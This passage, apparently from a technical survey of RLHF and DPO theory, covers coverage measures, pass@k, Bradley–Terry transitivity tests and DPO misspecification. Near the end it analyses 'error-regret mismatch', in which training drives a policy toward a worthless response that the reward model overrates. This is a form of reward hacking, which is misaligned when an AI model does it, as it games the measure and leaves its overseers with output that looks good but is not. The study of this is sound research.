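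A sampled log ratio can be negative, although the divergence is always at least zero. Adding π₀/π − 1 to each sampled value makes them all nonnegative. The added term averages zero over samples from π, so the expected value doesn't change. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the trained policy and 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference. The true divergence is 0.037. The plain log ratio is either 0.118 or −0.693, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the corrected value is either 0.007 or 0.307, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position removes the noise from sampling that token, but requires both models' full next-token probabilities.

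The correction backfires if we apply it to whole responses. In the normal model of log ratios from the section on sampling, with a KL divergence of 10, the ratio π₀/π averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 22,000.

A more basic weakness is that samples from the trained policy π can't show what it has stopped producing. Suppose the reference policy π₀ gives a correct answer 1 percent of the time, and training cuts this to one in a million while slightly raising the probability of every other answer. KL(π ‖ π₀) is only 0.01 nats, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts falls from 63 percent to 0.01 percent. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is eight times as large, and a developer can estimate it from the reference policy's samples.

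### Feature coverage

A reward model converts each prompt and response into a vector, the activations of its last layer, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If we treat these features as fixed, the theory of linear regression tells us how uncertain each estimated reward gap is. Let v be the difference between the vectors of two responses, and let A be the sum of vvᵀ over all the pairs that people compared. The uncertainty is proportional to √h, where

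h = vᵀ (A + λI)⁻¹ v

and λ is a small positive constant. This h is a ridge leverage score, which Steier lists as a proxy for coverage. It is small when the compared pairs differ a lot in the direction v. With 4,096 features the matrix has about 17 million entries, so the calculation is cheap.

Developers can use h pessimistically, by subtracting a multiple of √h from the estimated reward, or actively, by having people judge the pairs with the highest h. One judgment lowers a pair's score from h to h/(1 + h), so a score of 5 drops to 0.83 while a score of 0.01 hardly changes.

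These uses differ in the earlier example, where about one answer in a million has both a citation and a worked example. After 900 comparisons of random pairs, people have almost certainly never judged an answer with both. But h is only 0.01 for "both" against "plain", compared with 0.0033 for "citation" against "plain". If people's choices are close to even, the standard errors of the estimated reward gaps are about 0.2 and 0.12, respectively.

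If readers find the combination tedious, the real error could be much larger than 0.2, and a penalty based on h would be far too small. An active method does better here because it needs h only to rank the pairs correctly, not to have the right size. "Both" against "plain" has the highest score of any pair, so people would be asked to judge it first, and their judgments would reveal the problem.

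Steier warns that applying linear theory to arbitrary features of a deep network violates the realizability assumption and can produce misleading confidence. The result can also depend heavily on the developer's choice of λ. If the data do not vary in the direction of v, h is the squared length of v divided by λ.

Features may also change during training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared published language models with linear approximations around their starting points. The KL divergence between model and approximation ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and was 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on demonstrations. A fixed-feature description therefore seems more plausible for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning on demonstrations. However, the approximation is linear in all of a model's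 parameters rather than in its last layer, and it describes policies, not reward models. It also began to fail during long training on hard problems.

### Disagreement among reward models

A developer who doesn't want to assume fixed features can train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds or different subsets of the data. If their scores for a response differ widely, the data don't determine its quality. A pessimistic method uses the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Five models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one, unless they share most of their parameters, which also makes them more alike.

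The theory concerns the largest disagreement between any two reward models that fit the data, and a small ensemble gives only a lower limit on that. In the four-response problem, two reward models can fit equally well. If each of five training runs produced one of them at random, all five would agree 6 percent of the time. If training produced the same one nine times out of ten, all five would agree 59 percent of the time.

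Real ensembles probably have such tendencies, because their members usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same annotators. If the annotators reward confident wrong answers, every member will learn to reward them too, and adding members won't correct this.

### Where the compared responses lie

Calculating the reference policy's probability for each compared response also takes little compute. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that these probabilities help determine which training method works. They studied small artificial problems and full-scale fine-tuning with two preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Sampling new responses during training generally helped when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When the compared responses were themselves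 unlikely under that policy, methods that explicitly lower the probability of losing responses, such as DPO, helped. When the best responses were already likely, ordinary fine-tuning on good responses could be enough.

Many of the theorems assume that the reference policy generated the responses being compared, and this measure is relevant to that assumption. If another model μ generated them, the denominator of the coverage ratio should contain μ's probabilities.

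A low probability is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the reference policy π₀ assigns its own 200-token responses an average negative log-probability of 300 nats, and assigns the compared responses, which come from μ, an average of 340. If μ's responses are as varied as the reference policy's, then KL(μ ‖ π₀) is about 40. The divergence is smaller if they are more varied and larger if they are less varied, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

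Measuring where the best responses lie is even harder, because finding them requires knowing the true reward. A developer can look at the responses that won their comparisons, but each is only the better of two.

### A policy's value or win rate

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, relate coverage to a policy's performance, which seems easier to estimate. They want to choose a policy π for collecting new comparisons, and a good choice covers the best KL-regularized policy π*. They measure this coverage with C, the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over responses from π*.

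Define a policy's value J(π) as its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The formula for π* then implies that

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

So a policy that is close to π* in value is close to it in KL divergence. To get from KL divergence to coverage, let t = π*(y|x)/π(y|x) for a response drawn from π. The average of t is 1, so the KL divergence is the average of t − 1 − log t, and C − 1 is the average of (t − 1)². If t is never greater than x, then (t − 1)² is never greater than κ(x) × (t − 1 − log t), where κ(x) = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x). This gives their bound:

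C ≤ 1 + κ(x) × [J(π*) − J(π)] / β.

When rewards lie between 0 and R, one can consider only policies whose ratios to the reference lie within a factor of e^(R/β), so x is at most e^(2R/β). For large x, κ(x) is approximately x, so the bound on C is useful only when regularization is strong. With R = 1, β = 1 and a value gap of 0.1, C is at most 1.93. If β is 0.1 instead, the bound rises to 485 million, and the gap would have to shrink to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to bring it down to 2.

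Without regularization, the connection disappears. Suppose one response is best and another is almost as good. A policy that always gives the second has almost the highest possible value, but it never gives the first, so C is infinite.

Computing J also requires the true reward, so in practice Huang, Li and colleagues use win rates, which people can supply directly. Win rates give a lower bound on C instead, because a policy that loses badly to a nearly optimal rival must cover π* poorly. The bound is weak. By their formula, a win rate of 1 percent against π* itself shows only that C is at least 2.7, and a win rate of 0.1 percent shows that it is at least 7. A win rate of 50 percent adds no information, since C is always at least 1. Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that win rates can rule out some bad candidates but can't certify a good one.

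The experiment tested the approach on summarization with T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, using a reward model in place of people. The method beat iterative DPO without transfer 52 to 54 percent of the time and was roughly even with always using the best available source. The experiment tested the method for collecting data but did not test the connection between win rate and coverage.

### pass@k

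The most common measure of whether a model covers good responses is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled responses. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate this, a developer samples n responses, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k).

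The fraction is the probability that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.533. Putting p = 2/10 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.488, and this shortcut is too low on average.

When k equals n, the estimate for one problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 if none was, so a reliable figure requires many problems. Sampling 256 responses to each of 500 problems means generating 128,000 responses.

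Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) can't measure the coverage profile, so *TailSFT* uses pass@16 as a stand-in. A theorem by Chen and colleagues on best-of-N sampling connects the two. If the profile at N is at most one half, then 2N log(1/ε) samples are enough for best-of-k sampling to fall short of the target's average reward by at most ε plus the profile at N. With ε = 0.1 this is 4.6N samples, so a budget of 16 corresponds to N of about 3.5. The converse doesn't hold, because a model with poor coverage can still have a high pass@16 by finding a kind of correct answer that the target rarely gives.

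### Tournaments between checkpoints

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and usually pick the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Chen and colleagues propose using tournaments to pick one with a better coverage profile.

A simple tournament compares every pair of checkpoints on held-out responses from the target. A checkpoint's loss to another checkpoint is the share of these responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose largest loss is smallest. The only probabilities this requires are those the checkpoints assign to the responses.

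To see why it works, suppose the target distribution is itself one of the candidates. When responses are drawn from the target, a rival gives a response at least N times the target's probability at most 1/N of the time, because the ratio of the rival's probability to the target's can't average more than 1. So the target's worst loss is at most 1/N, and the winner's worst loss is no larger, apart from sampling error. This bound also applies to the winner's loss to the target, which is its coverage profile.

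We can try this on the two models from the graph example. The first gives the two rules' paths equal probability, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With N = 4, the first model never loses to the second. The second loses to the first on the 10 percent of responses that follow the rare rule, where the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The tournament therefore picks the first model, which is better for repeated sampling.

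A tournament between checkpoints can't detect responses that all of them miss. The procedure also needs responses from the target, which developers have when experts wrote demonstrations but not when they have only comparisons.

### Experiments that change the starting probability

If coverage matters as the theory suggests, raising a model's initial probability of a good response should make later training more successful. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In one task, they rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quotation in full. They first fine-tuned some models to produce the quotation more often and others to avoid it, then trained all of them by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

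| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Taught, before | Taught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The models that had learned to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. This fits the theory, since a model that never produces the quotation never receives a reward.

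Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9 to 10.2 percent of attempts after reinforcement learning. The rate for a model they had first fine-tuned on the correct solution rose from 26.6 to 85.9 percent. This is weaker evidence for coverage in general, because it concerns only one problem and because fine-tuning on a solution changes more than how often the model gives it.

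The two tasks together show that the starting probability isn't enough to predict the result. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5 percent on the quotation and reached 99.9 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 3.9 percent on the mathematics problem and stalled near 10 percent.

The kind of reward matters too. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the unmodified model reached 92.2 percent on the mathematics problem, higher than the model that had seen the solution. Partial credit lets a model improve step by step toward an answer it almost never gives at first. The model that had learned to avoid the answer still scored zero, although its partial credit rose. (A score of zero in 128 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent.)

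TailSFT, a method from Malladi and colleagues, is a more realistic test. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of demonstrations that the model already produces easily, which can take probability away from other good responses. TailSFT records the model's loss on each demonstration before training starts. In each batch, it then skips a fraction of the demonstrations, choosing those whose loss has fallen the most, and trains on the rest.

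Malladi and colleagues prove that, for some cutoff, an idealized version of this filter covers the target at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning does. The proof assumes that the target is the initial model restricted to correct responses, and it doesn't show how to find that cutoff.

On OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, TailSFT gave a higher pass@16 than ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The largest gain was from 24 to 41 percent, on a test of predicting a program's output, and the largest drop was 2.7 points. The effects on pass@1 were mixed.

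The researchers then trained pairs of these models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In all five comparisons, the model that started from TailSFT finished with a higher pass@1, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the three coding comparisons, it had started with a lower pass@1. In one pair, for example, the TailSFT model rose from 51.4 to 73.5 percent, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning rose from 53.0 to 69.6 percent. A developer choosing between those two starting models by pass@1 would have picked the one that finished lower, while choosing by pass@16 would have picked the one that finished higher.

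Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to predict where TailSFT will help, using problems that the original model solves in some but not all of 16 attempts. For each problem, the developer estimates how much ordinary fine-tuning changes pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, then divides the total losses by the total gains. If one problem's success rate per attempt falls from 10 to 5 percent, its pass@16 falls by 0.255. If another's rises from 1 to 3 percent, its pass@16 rises by 0.237, so the ratio for the two is 1.07. TailSFT improved pass@16 on the sometimes-solved problems in 10 of the 11 combinations with a ratio above 1 and left it essentially unchanged in the other.

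### Training that finds fewer solutions

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics, using three random seeds. On the Omni-MATH test set, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent. That drop is about one standard deviation across seeds, so it could be noise.

The damage is clearer on what Zhou calls boundary prompts, which the original model solves in fewer than 10 percent of attempts but has more than a 40 percent chance of solving at least once in 256. On these, pass@256 fell by 39 points. A group of eight responses to such a prompt usually contains no correct answer (92 percent of the time if the success rate is 1 percent), and GRPO then learns nothing from the group because all eight scores are equal. Updates from other prompts still change the shared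 parameters and can erase the rare solution. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective would have made every correct answer more probable, so Zhou attributes the loss to training on small samples.

An apparent inconsistency in its counts weakens the study. It reports about 654 boundary prompts that the original model solved and the trained one didn't, but only about 201 boundary prompts in total. Either the two counts refer to different sets of prompts or one of them is wrong.

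Zhou also tried a remedy for prompts that the original model fails eight times out of eight. On those prompts, the only training signal is a penalty for moving away from the original model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0 percent and pass@256 to 73.0 percent, which suggests that even a crude coverage estimate can be useful during training.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar decline. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a full set of mathematics problems, pass@128 fell on all three of their benchmarks, most sharply on Minerva, from 53.9 to 48.8 percent. Training only on hard problems gave 53.0 percent on Minerva and small gains on the other two.

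They argue that such totals can hide real progress. In a longer run on hard problems, overall pass@128 declined, while pass@128 on problems the original model had never solved rose steadily. Part of such an increase can be an artifact of sampling. A problem with a 0.5 percent success rate has a 53 percent chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and a new set of 128 attempts would then solve it 47 percent of the time without any training. A fair test compares the trained model with fresh samples from the original. The steady rise during training and the weaker result Nguyen and colleagues got from the full dataset suggest that some of the gain was real.

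Some changes to a model also leave pass@k unchanged, because it depends only on the total probability of correct responses. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solution to each problem. GRPO made the model's outputs less varied on three measures, and fine-tuning made them more varied, with no overlap between seeds. Even among correct solutions, those from GRPO had 15 percent less variety in their three-word sequences. Yet pass@32 was 96.9 percent for GRPO and 97.2 percent for fine-tuning.

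The experiment used one small model, 100 test problems and two or three seeds, and Rath and colleagues estimate that it could have missed differences in pass@k of 2 to 3 points. Their mathematical point, that models with the same pass@k can differ in coverage, doesn't depend on the experiment. Suppose a problem has ten equally good solution methods and the target uses each one a tenth of the time. Two models each answer correctly half the time, but the first almost always uses the same method while the second uses all ten equally. Their pass@k is identical for every k. The first model almost never uses the other nine methods, which make up 90 percent of the target's responses, so its coverage profile at N = 4 is 0.9. The second underweights each method by a factor of only 2, so its profile is 0.

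This difference matters only when people prefer some correct answers to others, as they do in preference learning.

### Why pass@k does not carry over to human preferences

Computing pass@k requires a rule for deciding whether a response passes. Mathematics problems and programming tasks often come with such a rule. Comparisons don't provide one because they reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so no reward threshold means the same thing for every prompt.

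If a response instead passed whenever an annotator preferred it to a fixed answer, random variation in annotators' choices would inflate pass@8. When a model's responses are exactly as good as the fixed answer, each wins half the time, so at least one of eight wins 99.6 percent of the time even though none is better. Repeated judgments would reduce the problem, but judging 16 responses to each of 500 prompts ten times takes 80,000 judgments.

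A reward model could judge the responses more cheaply, but raising k makes the measure less trustworthy because it gives the reward model more chances to pass a bad response. If it wrongly passes one bad response in a thousand, a model that never gives a good response will have a measured pass@1,000 of 63 percent.

The table sets out what each measure can stand for and where it fails.

| Measure | Theoretical target | Known failures |
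|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Coverage of the trained policy by the reference policy | Allows enormous ratios on rare responses; barely registers good responses that the policy has stopped giving |
| Leverage score in last-layer features | Uncertainty in the reward gap between two responses | Assumes reward is linear in fixed features; depends on λ where data are missing |
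| Disagreement among reward models | Largest disagreement between reward models that fit the data | Gives only a lower limit; members share a starting model and annotators |
| Probability of compared responses under the reference policy | Match between the data and the reference policy | Depends on the unknown variety of the data; doesn't locate the best responses |
| Policy value | Upper limit on the coefficient for covering the best KL-regularized policy | Needs the true reward; limit is exponential in R/β |
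| Win rate | Lower limit on the same coefficient | Can expose very poor coverage but can't certify good coverage |
| pass@k | Coverage of correct responses as a group | Needs a checkable answer; ignores which correct responses the model gives; totals can hide opposite changes on easy and hard problems |
| Tournament between checkpoints | Coverage profile | Needs responses from the target; misses failures that all checkpoints share |

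## Testing the assumptions about preferences and reward models

Good coverage isn't enough for a guarantee to hold if its other assumptions are badly wrong. Most of the theorems assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the class of candidate models contains the true reward or the optimal policy. There is evidence against both assumptions. A false assumption can still be harmless if training produces a policy about as good as the theorem guarantees.

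### What the Bradley–Terry model implies

Suppose response A beats B in 73 percent of comparisons, and B also beats C in 73 percent. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 73 percent. The Bradley–Terry model requires exactly 88 percent, because a win rate of 73 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and two such gaps add up to 2.

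The model also makes annotator disagreement depend only on the reward gap, which is often unrealistic. Nearly everyone would prefer a draft without a spelling mistake to the same draft with one, although the mistake hardly matters. Two unrelated essays might divide annotators even if they differ much more in quality.

Some violations do little damage. If annotators choose at random 20 percent of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, a true reward gap of 3 produces a win rate of 86 percent instead of 95. A reward model fitted to that pair gives a gap of 1.8. The better response still gets the higher reward, and training on the smaller gap has much the same effect as training with a larger β.

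### A population whose pooled preferences form a cycle

A more serious violation can arise when annotators disagree with each other, even if each one is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators assign these rewards to three responses:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A beats B 88 percent of the time in the first and third groups and 2 percent of the time in the second, which averages to 59 percent. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each 59 percent of the time. The pooled preferences violate even weak transitivity, so no reward function can represent them.

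If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward model gives the three responses equal rewards. The model mispredicts every win rate, but the responses do have equal average rewards across the groups, so these errors don't matter to a developer who wants to maximize average reward.

The result is worse if annotators compare only A with B and B with C. The reward model then ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 68 percent of the time, when C usually wins. If A's reward is 0.5 lower in every group, A still beats B 55 percent of the time, so training favors A even though its average reward is the lowest of the three.

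Pairwise choices don't reveal which groups of annotators exist. If half of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the general result that identifying types of annotators requires rankings of three or more responses.

Developers can avoid assuming a reward or transitive preferences by estimating directly how often one response beats another. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes several methods that do this. These methods are subject to the impossibility result from the section on proofs, in which data that covered an unbeaten policy were not enough to find one.

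### How the tests work

A single cycle is weak evidence against transitivity. If three responses are equally good and annotators judge each pair once, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) notes that data from a true Bradley–Terry model often contain cycles when scores are close.

Most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for more violations than chance would produce. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that finding too few violations to reject transitivity doesn't show that it holds. There may be too little data to detect the violations.

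The null hypothesis in Toyoda's own test is instead that transitivity fails somewhere, and rejecting it takes strong evidence. For each set of three items, the test measures how poorly the best-fitting intransitive pattern explains the results. To conclude that transitivity holds, with an error rate of 5 percent, the smallest of these values must exceed 4.23. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 percent of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair the value is 4.03, just below the threshold, and with 110 it is 4.43.

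The threshold doesn't depend on the number of items. But the test requires an equal number of independent comparisons for every pair, which is impractical when the items are a language model's possible responses. It also confirms only weak transitivity, a much weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model requires.

Bayes factors can also give evidence in either direction. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses them to compare an unrestricted model of choice with two kinds of transitivity, weak transitivity and a kind that holds when choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. For three responses, a mixture requires the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A to add up to between 1 and 2. They add up to 1.78 in the example of the three groups, so the pooled choices meet this condition but fail weak transitivity.

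Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested whether contest results follow the Bradley–Terry model in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. They split a set of contests at random, estimated every player's score from one part, and checked whether those scores could improve a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the other part. If the model were right, the scores would add only noise.

### What the tests found

Tang, Wang and Jin rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight of their datasets. Seven came from games such as chess and tennis. The eighth, for which they used a variant of the test, came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing language models. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, a deviation as large as the one in these votes would occur in about one in a thousand samples.

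This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because the test assigns scores to language models, not to individual responses. Even if people judged responses exactly as Bradley–Terry describes, averaging over prompts could make the win rates between models deviate from it, just as averaging over groups did above.

The Bradley–Terry model still predicted well, even though it was false. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the Elo system, which updates Bradley–Terry scores after each contest, had an average log loss of 0.6607. Using each pair's past win rate gave 0.6619, and always predicting a 50% chance would give 0.693. More flexible systems beat every Elo-like system on only one dataset, which came from the card game Hearthstone and had few players with many games each.

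Tang, Wang and Jin give a guarantee for Elo that doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. For any sequence of contests, Elo's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of Bradley–Terry scores by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of contests. A more flexible system might eventually fit better, but having more parameters to estimate adds to its loss. The guarantee covers only contests that take place, so in preference learning it leaves out responses that a newly trained policy gives but nobody has compared. Tang, Wang and Jin also warn that Elo can produce inconsistent rankings under some ways of choosing opponents, even when the true preferences are transitive.

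Language models used as judges also violate transitivity. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three language models at a time. Its preferences formed cycles on 4 to 8.5 percent of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21 to 23 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from arbitrary choices.

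When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the cycles disappeared, but the models' rankings still depended on which model was the baseline. They compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 percent, so the assumption was still useful for ranking whole models even though it was false for this judge.

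Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested for violations of strong transitivity, which any preference model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise must satisfy. When they held the wording and order of the options fixed, they found significant violations for every language model on every task.

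A mixture of several orderings usually predicted the models' choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The same kind of mixture was also fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One ordering, with a weight of 59 percent, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 percent, favored doctors and executives over them.

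These percentages depend on the assumption that each ordering follows a noisy Bradley–Terry model, because pairwise choices alone can't identify groups. Also, not every ordering in a mixture represents a set of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third-largest of 50 American cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

### How DPO-trained models rank the compared responses

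*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether trained models reach the optimum that the theorems assume. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

They tested four open models, including two already trained with DPO, on the AlpacaFarm dataset. Ranking accuracy was only 40 to 42 percent. This figure partly reflects length, because longer responses have lower probabilities and preferred responses tend to be longer. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised accuracy to 53 or 54 percent.

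The exact solution of the DPO or RLHF objective would do much better. If a share α of annotators prefers the winner, that solution satisfies

π(winner|x)/π(loser|x) = [π₀(winner|x)/π₀(loser|x)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the last factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The exact solution therefore ranks the winner higher unless the reference policy gives the loser more than about a million times the winner's probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated the median accuracy that perfect training should give each of their four models over a range of β. Without the length adjustment, these medians ranged from 93 to 99 percent.

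That estimate may be too high because it depends on knowing α. Three annotators who each have an 80 percent chance of preferring the winner will all agree about half the time, which makes α look close to 1. But a modest overestimate of α seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. When the model's loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss formula helps explain this. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If the reference policy favors the loser by 20 nats and β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.13 before the ranking becomes correct. At that point, the model's implicit reward gives the winner an 88 percent chance of being preferred. If only 80 percent of annotators prefer the winner,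 even perfect training leaves the ranking wrong.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still give good responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but that win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Stopping training early can therefore give a better model, but one far from the optimum the theorems describe.

A later study suggests that DPO can improve rankings considerably on pairs like those in its training data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) trained three newer models on part of RewardBench 2, a set of ranked responses. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose by 55 to 77 percent relative to its original value. After training on a different dataset, UltraFeedback, the relative change was between −8 and +14 percent. This isn't a direct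 replication of the 2024 study, because the models and data differ.

### When the policy class cannot express the true reward

Even perfect optimization can fail if the policy class is too restricted. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the true choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. In the limit of unlimited data, this weighting matters only if the policy class can't represent the true reward, in which case it can determine the result.

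The example has three responses (best, decent and poor) with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each the same probability. Training can adjust only one number, θ, and the probabilities of best, decent and poor are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Training can therefore make the decent response more probable relative to the poor one only by making the best response less probable.

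Suppose nearly all comparisons pair the decent response with the poor one. The decent response usually wins, so DPO increases θ. The table gives the results for β = 1 with unlimited data.

| Policy | Best | Decent | Poor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly decent against poor | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly best against decent | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
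| RLHF with the exact reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the first DPO run, average reward falls below that of the reference policy, even though coverage is excellent, since no policy can make a response more than three times as probable as the reference policy does. This is consistent with the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for DPO under global coverage. Their bound multiplies coverage by the error of the implicit reward, and here that error stays large no matter how much data one collects.

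The RLHF result assumes a separate reward model that has learned the true reward. With such a model, RLHF picks the best policy in the restricted class and can't do worse than the reference policy. A restricted policy class therefore harms RLHF less than it harms DPO, provided the reward model is accurate.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty discourages combinations of these numbers that would change RLHF's optimal policy. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to the rewards of both the best and decent responses. The policy then has to account only for the remaining +0.5 and −0.5, so it moves toward the best response. They prove that, for large enough β, the idealized version comes arbitrarily close to the RLHF solution.

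They also tried AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The model initially answered 25.4 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's improvement over DPO is large, but it may not come entirely from the mechanism in the proof. AuxDPO adds two adjustable numbers for every comparison, and these might also help the model disregard mislabeled pairs.

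### Why a small reward error can cause a large shortfall

The bounds take the reward model's average error as given, but the same average error can have very different consequences. Suppose 99.9 percent of the reference policy's output consists of responses with a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model scores correctly. The other 0.1 percent is a single response with a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores at 1. The reward model's mean squared error is then only 0.001, and at most 0.2 percent of random pairs from the reference policy include the misjudged response.

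At β = 0.1, the exact RLHF solution gives the worthless response 13 percent of the time. At β = 0.05, it does so 96 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret means the shortfall. They prove that a low enough error guarantees a small shortfall, but that for any fixed error some data distributions allow a large one. How low the error must be depends on how rare the misjudged responses can be, which is again the problem of coverage.

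The inequality that Tang, Chen and He prove, which multiplies reward error by a coverage factor, still holds when realizability fails, because it uses the reward model's actual error, whatever the cause. But if no reward model in the class has a root-mean-square error below 0.05 and the coverage factor is 10, the inequality can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in a policy's estimated average reward, no matter how many comparisons people make.

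Tang, Chen and He also separate the effect of new prompts from that of a new policy. Suppose medical questions are 1 percent of the labeled prompts but 10 percent of those in use. This change in prompts alone multiplies the bound by up to 1.35.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. The speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across responses from the policy being trained.

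A reward model may rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose the policy nearly always gives one of two responses, and the reward model scores these 0.51 and 0.50 and all others much lower. Both scores are close to the average reward, so policy gradient hardly changes the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound about ten times as large.

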